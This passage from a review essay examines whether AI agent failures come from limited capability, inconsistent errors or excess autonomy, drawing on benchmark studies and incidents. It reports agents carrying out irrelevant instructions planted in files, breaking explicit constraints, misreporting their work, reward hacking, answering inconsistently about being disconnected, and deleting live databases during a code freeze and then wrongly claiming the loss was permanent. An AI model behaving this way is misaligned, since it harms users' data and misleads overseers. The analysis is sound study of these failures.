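Standard training made the model more accurate, but wrong answers also became more common because the model almost stopped declining to answer. The same training made a 14-billion-parameter model both less accurate and less likely to decline, so this trade-off isn't a general rule. The targeted training partly carried over to Sudoku, which the 8B model had not practised. Its wrong Sudoku answers fell from 42.5% to 17%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

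These are small models from 2025, and Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably in newer ones. But a model that succeeds at 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Models got better at telling their successes from their failures in customer service, but not in the research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones.

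Sometimes the right response is to ask for help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and programming tasks and left three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. An agent could fill a gap only by asking a language model that played a human colleague and answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. The agents had three attempts at each task, and these are the results for the database tasks:

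| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did equally well with full information, but GPT-5.4 solved more than three times as many tasks when the models had to ask for missing information. On the programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with full information, solving 85%, but solved only 5% when it had to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 69% to 9%.

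The success rates understate how well the agents spotted gaps, because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each gap would ask about all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. Agents also sometimes failed after noticing a problem. Trinh and colleagues classed some of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on the database tasks as failures of alignment, and in 45% of these the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

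Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B by rewarding relevant questions and slightly penalizing useless ones. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on database tasks improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. Developers can therefore teach a model to ask for help without making it larger.

### Misreading what the user wants

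In the checkout example, the agent can see from the payment records that a retry would charge customers twice, so it doesn't need to ask anyone. Liu and colleagues built their main experiment around gaps of this kind. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five requirements, like a request from someone who only partly understood the problem. The agent could work out the others from the code and records or by running tests.

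On their first try, the eight frontier models met all five requirements in only 3% to 28% of tasks, 53 to 67 percentage points below their results with full instructions. After a failed try, a simulated user described what had gone wrong, such as a customer being charged twice, and the model could try again. After four tries, the models had succeeded in 23% to 63% of tasks.

In 72 of the 100 failures they audited, Liu and colleagues found that the agent had mishandled evidence about the requirements:

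- In 25, it made up a rule of its own although the project documented a different one.
- In 21, a test that the agent itself had run revealed the error, and the agent never fixed it.
- In 11, it repaired the case the user had reported but not the underlying fault.
- In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it.
- In 5, it never ran the test that would have settled the matter.

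Capability explains part of this. The small models never met all five requirements with incomplete instructions, even after four tries. But a frontier model that did well with full instructions did not necessarily do well with incomplete ones. GLM-5.3-Flash did slightly better than Kimi-K3 with full instructions (78% against 75%), but succeeded half as often on the first try with incomplete ones (11% against 22%).

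The models were also capable of some of the work they failed to do. Liu and colleagues ran the same frontier models with two sets of standing instructions, one to treat the user's request as the complete specification and the other to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. The second set raised the share of requirements that the models met on the first try by 16 to 34 percentage points. When models had to write a plan before starting work, one of the three tested succeeded as often as before and two succeeded less often.

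Liu and colleagues designed these tasks to contain gaps, but real requests often have them too. In 100 real coding sessions, they found that 56% of opening instructions left out something the job turned out to need. By studying the project, an agent could have inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent that searches its surroundings for clues will also come across instructions irrelevant to its task. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use the clues and ignore those instructions. They adapted tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents use a computer's command line. They removed a necessary detail from each request and put it somewhere the agent would normally look, such as a comment in a file. They placed an irrelevant instruction beside it, such as one to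 save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

They scored each model on two things. One was how often it completed the task after seeing the missing detail, counting only tasks it could do with the original instructions. The other was how often it ignored the irrelevant instruction after seeing it. Multiplying the two gives a score for what Mavali and colleagues call task alignment. They tested ten models, including these four:

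| Model | Original tasks solved | Used the missing detail | Ignored the irrelevant instruction | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

These results are hard to explain by capability alone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally good at the original tasks, but Claude ignored the irrelevant instruction more than three times as often. GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many tasks as Qwen-3.6, but it was also much more likely to do things nobody asked for. It often finished the user's task and also carried out the irrelevant instruction, so it did not lack the ability to do the work.

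The difference probably comes from how developers train models to treat text in files. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would ignore the extra instruction because the user had not given it, while GPT-5.5 treated the instruction as part of the job. The extra instructions were harmless, so the models might be more careful with dangerous ones.

Rabanser and colleagues studied customer service agents that had explicit rules, such as checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount. The most capable models from each developer broke these rules least often. Greater capability, or the training that comes with it, may therefore make models better at obeying stated rules without making them better at leaving alone things the instructions don't mention.

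### What developers complain about

Real sessions with coding agents can include failures that benchmark designers did not anticipate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 such sessions from 1,639 software projects. With the help of a language model, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

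The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread the developer's intention in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, and wrote faulty code in 18%. An episode could fall into more than one category. In one example of a broken constraint, a developer wanted a minimal change to let one database column be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less frequent per message developers sent. The capability explanation predicts this decline, although the tools and the work people gave them also changed over that period. Faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share. Broken constraints and false reports may still have become less frequent, but more slowly than the other failures.

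The share of broken constraints grew both for agents built into code editors and for those run from the command line. The trend for false reports was not statistically significant within either group. Command-line agents had more false reports and made up more of the later sessions, so their growing use may explain much of the overall trend in false reports. Developers tend to fix small bugs without comment, so the logs probably undercount faulty code.

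The logs are much less informative about causes. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of the episodes, rising to about half for faulty code and false reports. An agent that wrongly claims its tests passed may have skipped them or run them and misreported the result, and the conversation can look the same either way. The most common cause they assigned, at 36%, was failure to follow a clear instruction. They used this label when no more specific cause fitted, so it describes what happened more than it explains why.

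### Can every failure be called a lack of intelligence?

A defender of the capability explanation could reply that it takes intelligence to know which instructions matter and when to ask for help. Mavali and colleagues themselves call task alignment a capability. On this view, GPT-5.5 carried out the irrelevant instructions because it wasn't intelligent enough to ignore them or ask for help.

This reply can be given for any failure. If Claude had carried out the instructions and GPT-5.5 had ignored them, the defender could have said that Claude lacked wisdom. The reply even covers Bostrom's machine that makes its owner happy with electrodes, since a wiser machine would have known that the owner didn't want them. If every failure is taken as proof of too little intelligence, no possible result could count against the claim. The claim also can't help anyone decide whether to buy a better model,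 because it doesn't predict which failures that model would avoid.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a milder version of the objection, that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They agree that this holds for a perfect model, since a model that is always right is also consistent. But today's models are far from perfect, and two models with the same accuracy can fail differently. For instance, one might fail the same tasks every time while the other fails different tasks on each run.

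The capability explanation becomes testable again if its defenders choose a measure of capability in advance, base it on tasks other than the ones where the failure occurs, and predict that the failure becomes rarer as the measure rises. *Safetywashing* (2024), a large analysis of safety benchmarks, similarly calls for measuring how closely each safety score correlates with general capability. Where the correlation is high, developers can present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

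We can apply this check to the ten models that Mavali and colleagues tested, using success on the original tasks as the measure of capability. Capability has a correlation of 0.75 with using the missing detail, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Its correlation with ignoring the irrelevant instruction is only 0.22, and falls to −0.46 without Claude Opus 4.7. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the capability explanation is a good fit for failures to use the missing detail and a poor fit for failures to ignore the irrelevant instruction. The same check would work for groups of agents, which may also fail less in some ways as their members improve.

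Prompting can help show whether a model is unable to do something or merely doesn't do it by default, which a correlation can't show. Guan and colleagues told several models to say when they couldn't solve a puzzle. This made Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 decline more often, so at least some of their earlier wrong answers did not come from an inability to decline. The open model gpt-oss-120b still never declined, which could mean that it can't recognise its limits or that its training overrides the prompt.

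A narrower version of the claim is that agents lack the specific ability to spot what they don't know. Trinh and colleagues measured how many gaps each model asked about, and the evidence supports this version. It implies that a firm whose agents ask too few questions would do better to look for a model trained to ask than to follow the original claim and wait for one that scores higher on everything else.

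## Are capable models' errors random or aimed at a wrong goal?

One way to tell too little intelligence from too much is to give a model the same task many times and compare its failures. A model that fails differently each time looks incompetent, while one that produces the same wrong result every time looks more like Bostrom's machine, which pursues a wrong goal competently. Trying again may also fix a random error, but it will only repeat a consistent one.

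### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard formula for separating the two kinds of error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied it to AI models:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error incoherence:

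incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 10, and four systems answer the question many times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 9 half the time, 11 half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system that always outputs 14 and the one that alternates between 6 and 14 are equally inaccurate, but the first one's error is all bias and the second one's is all variance. The system that outputs 9 or 11 is far more accurate than either, but its incoherence is 1, like the second system's, because incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the size of the error.

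Across a set of pass-or-fail tests, incoherence is the chance that a failure picked at random would have been a pass on another run. If a model passes a single test with probability p, its squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence, the variance divided by the squared error, is p. A test that the model always fails adds nothing to the variance, whether the test was too hard or the model had some reason to fail it.

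### The survey that prompted the work

The idea of measuring this came from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who later worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*. People who warn about misaligned superintelligence usually assume that a very intelligent machine will also pursue a single goal very consistently. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, constantly undermine their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" is instead that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases.

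Fourteen researchers in neuroscience or machine learning helped test the theory. Some of them drew up lists of 60 entities in total, made up of AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which is roughly how well a single, consistent set of goals explains what an entity does. Nobody ranked both, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them the theory. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities one group considered more intelligent were the ones the other group considered less coherent.

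The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that intelligent behaviour may only look incoherent. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

Even if the ranking is right, a less coherent system isn't necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein treats a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has an effective capability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only half of it coherently has an effective capability of 50. For similar reasons, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the survey, recommends asking how much influence a system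 has on its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues used measurements instead of the raters' opinions. In the summer of 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench (in which an agent fixes bugs in real software). The team also asked safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

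Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also changed between attempts, so some of the variance there comes from sensitivity to the examples rather than chance.

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned and found that incoherence rose with length in every setting. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions an agent took. The rise was steeper for some models than others. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started with the lowest incoherence but had the sharpest rise. Among the Qwen3 models, large and small ones had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the large ones answered more questions correctly.

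In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected. A tester who asked only once could not have reliably concluded whether the model resisted or accepted disconnection.

### Larger models

Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. On MMLU questions that needed little reasoning, larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models. On questions that needed the most reasoning, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both kinds of question, but on the hard ones bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

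Results from other model families are mixed. On the hardest MMLU questions, incoherence tended to rise with size for Google's Gemma3 but not for Meta's Llama3. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemma3's incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The evidence supports the conclusion that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its remaining errors more consistent, but it doesn't show that larger models are generally more incoherent.

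Hägele and colleagues also used a small artificial task to test whether a model learns the right goal before it learns to pursue that goal reliably. They wrote a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate its steps. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and were trained on data from 20,000 paths.

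Hägele and colleagues let each trained network take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended up from the lowest point. Larger networks came closer, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. They conclude that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path without straying.

This is only a loose guide to language models with goals of their own. The training data contained one correct goal, so no network had the chance to learn a wrong one. The critical post adds that the small networks' bias came from being unable to follow the path, not from pursuing a different goal. Variance also has a slightly different meaning here. The networks always chose the most likely next token, so their results varied with the starting point, not between repeated attempts from the same one.

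### Averaging several attempts

If an error is random, combining attempts should reduce it. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same.

For the system that answers 10 or 14, one attempt has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4. Averaging four attempts cuts the variance to 1, so the total error falls from 8 to 5 and incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Further averaging can't bring the error below the squared bias of 4. Averaging doesn't reduce the error of the system that always answers 14.

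Averaging works for answers but seldom for actions. An agent can draft 32 replies to a customer before anyone sends one, but it can't average over repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to help in a similar way. They suspect error correction is why a larger reasoning budget (the amount of thinking a user allows a model) slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

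### The ordinary meaning of "incoherence"

The critical post's main objection is to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, so it sounds unlikely to take over anything. The measure doesn't capture those traits. A broken program that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this definition. A nearly perfect system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of almost 1, yet it could still be very good at achieving its goals.

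*Latent Coherence* (2026) illustrates how much the two meanings of incoherence differ. It tested whether seven models' probability estimates fit together. For example, if a model gives a 30% chance of snow, an 80% chance that a train is late if it snows and a 10% chance if it doesn't, it should give a 31% chance that the train is late. Two models came within about 2 percentage points of consistency on average, but others contradicted themselves in ways that persisted when the question was reworded and that repeated sampling would not remove. A model that contradicts itself in the same way every time is incoherent in the ordinary sense but has low error incoherence.

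Doing different things on different occasions can also be sensible, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models performed 19 tasks over 1,140 runs. They usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they gave those tools. This variation had no significant relation to success. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoid mistaking harmless variation for error by comparing outcomes with a known right answer. But their analysis of open-ended safety answers measures only how much the answers differ, and two differently worded answers may be equally good.

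One of the paper's researchers accepted part of the criticism in the comments below the post and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", but the current version's abstract calls it "error-incoherence". The accompanying blog post originally summed up the results on size as "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". Hägele and colleagues revised it in response to the criticism, and it now claims only that scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent.

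This objection doesn't undermine the measurements, because the critic disputes what they mean, not how the researchers made them. But the measurements give much weaker support for conclusions about superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues still regard their results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. That follows only if the mix of errors on exam questions and software repairs carries over to systems and situations that don't exist yet.

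### Does longer reasoning cause random errors?

Models reason longer on harder questions, so the rise in incoherence could come from difficulty rather than from longer reasoning. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* considered the result obvious. The commenter argued that models make more mistakes on hard tasks but nobody expects them to misbehave deliberately more often, so mistakes should make up more of the error.

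But this treats every mistake as random, and many are consistent. When a pass-or-fail task becomes so hard that a model goes from failing half the time to always failing, its incoherence on that task falls from 0.5 to 0. Incoherence can therefore fall as errors increase, so the rise that Hägele and colleagues found was not inevitable.

They also tried to remove the effect of difficulty by dividing a model's attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual for that question and those with less. The two halves had similar accuracy, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts with more actions than usual.

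This comparison rules out the simplest version of the objection, since both halves contain the same questions. But on a given question, a short argument might make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a long argument could make any of three look plausible. Answers from long attempts would then vary more, even at the same accuracy, because of how the question is built and not because the model's reasoning had become less coherent.

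Testing whether longer reasoning causes incoherence would require changing the amount of reasoning while keeping the question fixed. Changing a model's reasoning budget comes close to this, and allowing more reasoning slightly lowered incoherence in most of the models. The test isn't clean, because developers haven't published how these budgets work, and a larger budget may also prompt a model to check itself more. Still, the result suggests that unusually long reasoning is more likely to be a sign that an attempt is in trouble than the cause of the trouble.

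Hägele and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that incoherence rises with length because variance builds up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it. This can't be the whole explanation, because bias builds up too. Suppose each step pushes the result off course by 0.1 in the same direction and adds independent random error with a variance of 1. After 10 steps the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 10, so incoherence is 0.91. After 1,000 steps the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance is 1,000, so incoherence has fallen to 0.09.

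Incoherence can keep rising if a single early mistake sends a run in a new direction and different runs make different mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) offers some support for the first condition. Human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 agent runs. After its first mistake, an agent recovered in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. These figures show that early mistakes tend to last, but not whether repeated runs of the same task go wrong in the same place.

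Long reasoning is therefore associated with inconsistent errors in the models and tasks that Hägele and colleagues tested, but they have not shown that reasoning longer makes errors more random.

### Different failures with the same score

Incoherence scores also group together failures that have different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a database of live customer records in some runs but not in others. It may have read early on that the records were live, then lost track of this over hundreds of steps. It may never have checked. Or it may have known and decided, in those runs, that deleting them was acceptable. All three explanations fit the same incoherence score, but only the third involves the agent's values.

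Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Repeating the warning just before the deletion should help an agent that had lost track of it, and giving the agent an explicit chance to check the records should help one that had never looked. Failures that persist after both changes are the most likely to come from bad judgement. Ying and colleagues have already run something like the first test, and violations stopped when they restored the operator's missing prohibitions. In experiments by Trinh and colleagues, agents rarely asked about gaps, which suggests that failing to check is common too.

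Bias is just as mixed. Hägele and colleagues themselves divide it into two parts:

bias = (average behaviour − what training rewarded) + (what training rewarded − what developers wanted)

Suppose developers want an agent to write working code, and they reward it in training for code that passes a set of tests. A weak agent may fail the tests, which is the first kind of bias. A strong agent may learn to pass them by exploiting a gap in what they check, which is the second kind. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. As models become more capable, the first kind of bias should shrink along with the variance, but the second stays until the developers fix the reward.

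Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaw of this sort, so their experiments can't show how often real training produces a model that consistently pursues the wrong thing. They conclude that developers should worry relatively more about badly chosen rewards. Bostrom's argument still largely holds for a capable system whose training rewarded the wrong goal, but their results make wrong goals that nobody trained for seem less likely.

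Measuring how incoherent an agent is helps someone decide whether to run a task again, but it doesn't identify whether the agent needs a better memory, a habit of checking its work or a different goal.

### Consistent errors in newer models

Later studies have tested newer models using different measures. Some found highly consistent errors unrelated to a hidden goal. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk from historical records. One program was meant to help child-welfare workers decide which reports to investigate. The workers need to know what would happen to a child if nobody intervened, but the records include many children who did better because somebody did intervene. A program that learns from all the records may rate a child as safe because similar children did well with help.

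Under the study's assumptions, the problem is straightforward to fix by training the program on the children whose cases nobody investigated, or by giving those cases suitable weights. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six older models used either fix in the child-welfare task or in a similar healthcare task. The five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, accounted for the problem in 23% of their child-welfare programs and 2% of their healthcare programs. If we count each program as a pass or a failure, incoherence on the healthcare task was at most 0.02.

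Missing instructions explain errors this consistent more simply than a model having a goal of its own. When the prompt spelled out what to predict, which assumption to make and how to do it, the models wrote suitable programs 99% to 100% of the time. The models weren't hiding the problem, either. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code failed to account for it. Some responses described the program as predicting risk under past practice.

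A misleading question can also cause consistent errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading detail. The detail reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the responses remained just as well explained and consistent. Many people would take a clear explanation and a repeated answer as signs that a model is right.

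Newer agents still vary a good deal between runs. In *Business Arena* (2026), models ran businesses in a simulated market, ten times each. Differences between models explained 64.8% of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same model explained the other 35.2%, so a single run is a poor guide to how an agent will do next time. The 35.2% is not a measure of error incoherence, because a business has no correct final worth to compare the results with.

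Rabanser and colleagues name consistency as one of the two parts of reliability that most need research. They calculate it for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A fall in consistency is therefore not necessarily a loss of ability, since an agent that improves from always failing to succeeding half the time also becomes less consistent.

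### Hidden goals and rare errors

If neither a consistent error nor a clear explanation reveals a model's goal, researchers have to change what the error would achieve. Suppose a model keeps recommending one supplier, and researchers suspect it favours that company. They can swap the suppliers' names and keep the products and prices the same. If the model still recommends the same name, it favours the company. If it still recommends the same product, it may have misjudged the product's quality. Repeating the original request another 30 times would not distinguish between these explanations.

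High incoherence doesn't rule out a wrong goal either, because the measure is an average over many tasks. A model could pass each of 999 tests 90% of the time and always take a forbidden action in the one remaining test. That action, the most worrying behaviour in the set, would only lower the model's incoherence from 0.90 to 0.89. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts is even harder to catch, since it has only a 3% chance of appearing in 30 attempts.

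A small share of the errors can also do most of the damage. Suppose one payment program makes a random mistake in a tenth of its runs and loses £10 each time. Another fails only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 runs, where it always makes the same mistake and loses £1 million. The random mistakes cost an average of £1 per run, and the rare one costs an average of £100. Every copy of the second program will make the same mistake in that situation, so running more copies doesn't protect against it.

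## When does a single system do harm because it is too capable or too free to act?

A payment program with a rare, consistent fault can lose £1 million only if someone lets it move that much money without approval. The harm an error does therefore depends on the system's autonomy as well as on the error. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how autonomy matters in practice by classifying 695 incidents in which an agent failed someone who was using or encountering it.

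### What changes with more autonomy

The researchers searched two public collections of news about AI failures, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They read the news reports on each incident to work out what role people had when the failure happened. They coded autonomy as low if a person took part in every step the agent contributed, and as high if the agent acted on its own decisions while people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. This gave 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high autonomy. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents and agreed almost perfectly on the level of autonomy.

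The incidents fell into 12 types of failure, which ranged from users not knowing that they were dealing with an AI to users becoming dependent on one. All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms:

| Type of failure | An incident at low autonomy | An incident at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices an error in time | Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 government report with invented references, which an academic spotted after publication. | Lovable's coding agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 apps went live with it. |
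| The agent exceeds the request | An image tool, asked to make a student's headshot more professional, lightened her skin. | OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen. |
| Nobody can repair the damage | Microsoft Copilot's false accusations against a journalist returned three days after their removal. | Google's Antigravity, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted a whole drive partition. |

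When systems had little autonomy, the failure was usually bad text or a bad picture, which often did little harm until a person relied on it. With high autonomy, the failure was more often a completed action. Actions also affected people who had never used the agent. In one case, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

Actions were also harder to reverse than false statements, which a publisher can correct, though not always successfully. Nobody can restore a file if the agent has deleted the backups as well. People often had no time to step in. Of the 60 incidents in which they could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, 54 were at high autonomy. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds.

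Systems with low autonomy were also involved in serious harm. The low-autonomy incidents include the deaths of three people after conversations with chatbots, two of them by suicide. Of the 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence, 49 involved low-autonomy systems, because a person can become attached to a system that only talks.

These counts describe what journalists reported, and a lost folder of family photographs is more newsworthy than a clumsy email. The search also missed some cases. When Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records they had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the two databases held about 230 more.

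A bigger gap is that nobody knows how often people used these systems without trouble. If people used low-autonomy systems ten times as often as high-autonomy ones, the counts would imply that high-autonomy systems were about five times as risky per use. If people used both equally often, high-autonomy systems would be about half as risky. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the size of the counts.

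They are less careful in arguing that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes rather than whether one occurs. They found all 12 types at both levels of autonomy, but this can't establish the claim, since each type could still be far rarer at one level. They also conclude that an agent's configuration shaped failures more often than its competence did, but they didn't measure competence. A chatbot that invents a newspaper article and a coding agent that wipes a drive differ in model, task and user as well as in autonomy. The controlled experiment by Ying and colleagues avoids this problem and is better evidence on the effect of autonomy.

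### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he had complained that the agent made unauthorised changes, overwrote code, lied and invented data. He still liked its writing and how it responded to ideas, and carried on. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database despite an explicit freeze on changes.

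The agent then told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. Lemkin seems to have believed this, but The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it, according to the news report in the AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025).

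Several changes could each have prevented the deletion:

- a model that obeyed the freeze
- an agent that could not write to the live database
- a rule that a person must approve any destructive command
- a decision by Lemkin to stop after a week of warning signs

Some facts support the capability explanation. Lemkin had stated the rule repeatedly, so the agent did not have to infer it. The agent also gave wrong information about a basic feature of the product it was part of. Rabanser and colleagues found that each developer's strongest models broke stated rules least often, so a stronger model would probably have made the deletion less likely. To measure how much less likely, someone would have to run several models on copies of the project under the same freeze and count the deletions.

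The autonomy explanation relies on the freeze having been only an instruction in a prompt. Wang and colleagues describe such an instruction as a request that the agent weighs against others, not a boundary it cannot cross. Replit's remedy was to build such a boundary. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes protect the data whichever model runs the agent. But they don't prove that the model was good enough, because a company can change its database settings much faster than it can get a better model.

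Many news stories quoted the agent's statements that it had acted without permission and had panicked. These statements are poor evidence of what caused the failure, because the agent produced them afterwards, in reply to an angry user, and had just been wrong about whether the data was recoverable.

The case gives no evidence that Replit's agent was too intelligent, since deleting a database takes little skill. Like Bundy's missile shield, it was unreliable and could act before anyone checked its actions.

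### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025 an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times later reported that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment" in which the software ran. A service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

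In a statement, Amazon rejected the newspaper's account and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the event extremely limited because it affected only a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault* quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer was using a role with overly broad permissions. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do.

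According to Neowin, AWS engineers claim that a different Amazon tool had also disrupted an internal service. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Their disagreement about the December outage is mainly over blame. Amazon does not address in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

Amazon's explanation suggests that Kiro was too free to act, although Amazon offered it to deny that AI was responsible. With a narrower role, Kiro could not have deleted the environment. Wang and colleagues, who rely on press reports, add that Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person approval that such changes normally needed. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. In both accounts, nobody else had to approve the deletion.

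The press account fits the explanation that the agent wasn't capable enough, since a better agent would have repaired the bug and left the service running. By Lewis's test, this explanation and the one based on permissions are both right, because either different permissions or a different choice by the agent would have prevented the outage.

Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. That is true, but it matters more how often Kiro and engineers make this mistake. If engineers with the same permissions had fixed similar bugs for years without deleting anything important, Kiro's judgement would be the more interesting cause, but if they had occasionally made the same mistake, the more interesting cause would be the permissions. Amazon gives no figures that would settle this, and it has a commercial interest in the answer because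 it sells Kiro.

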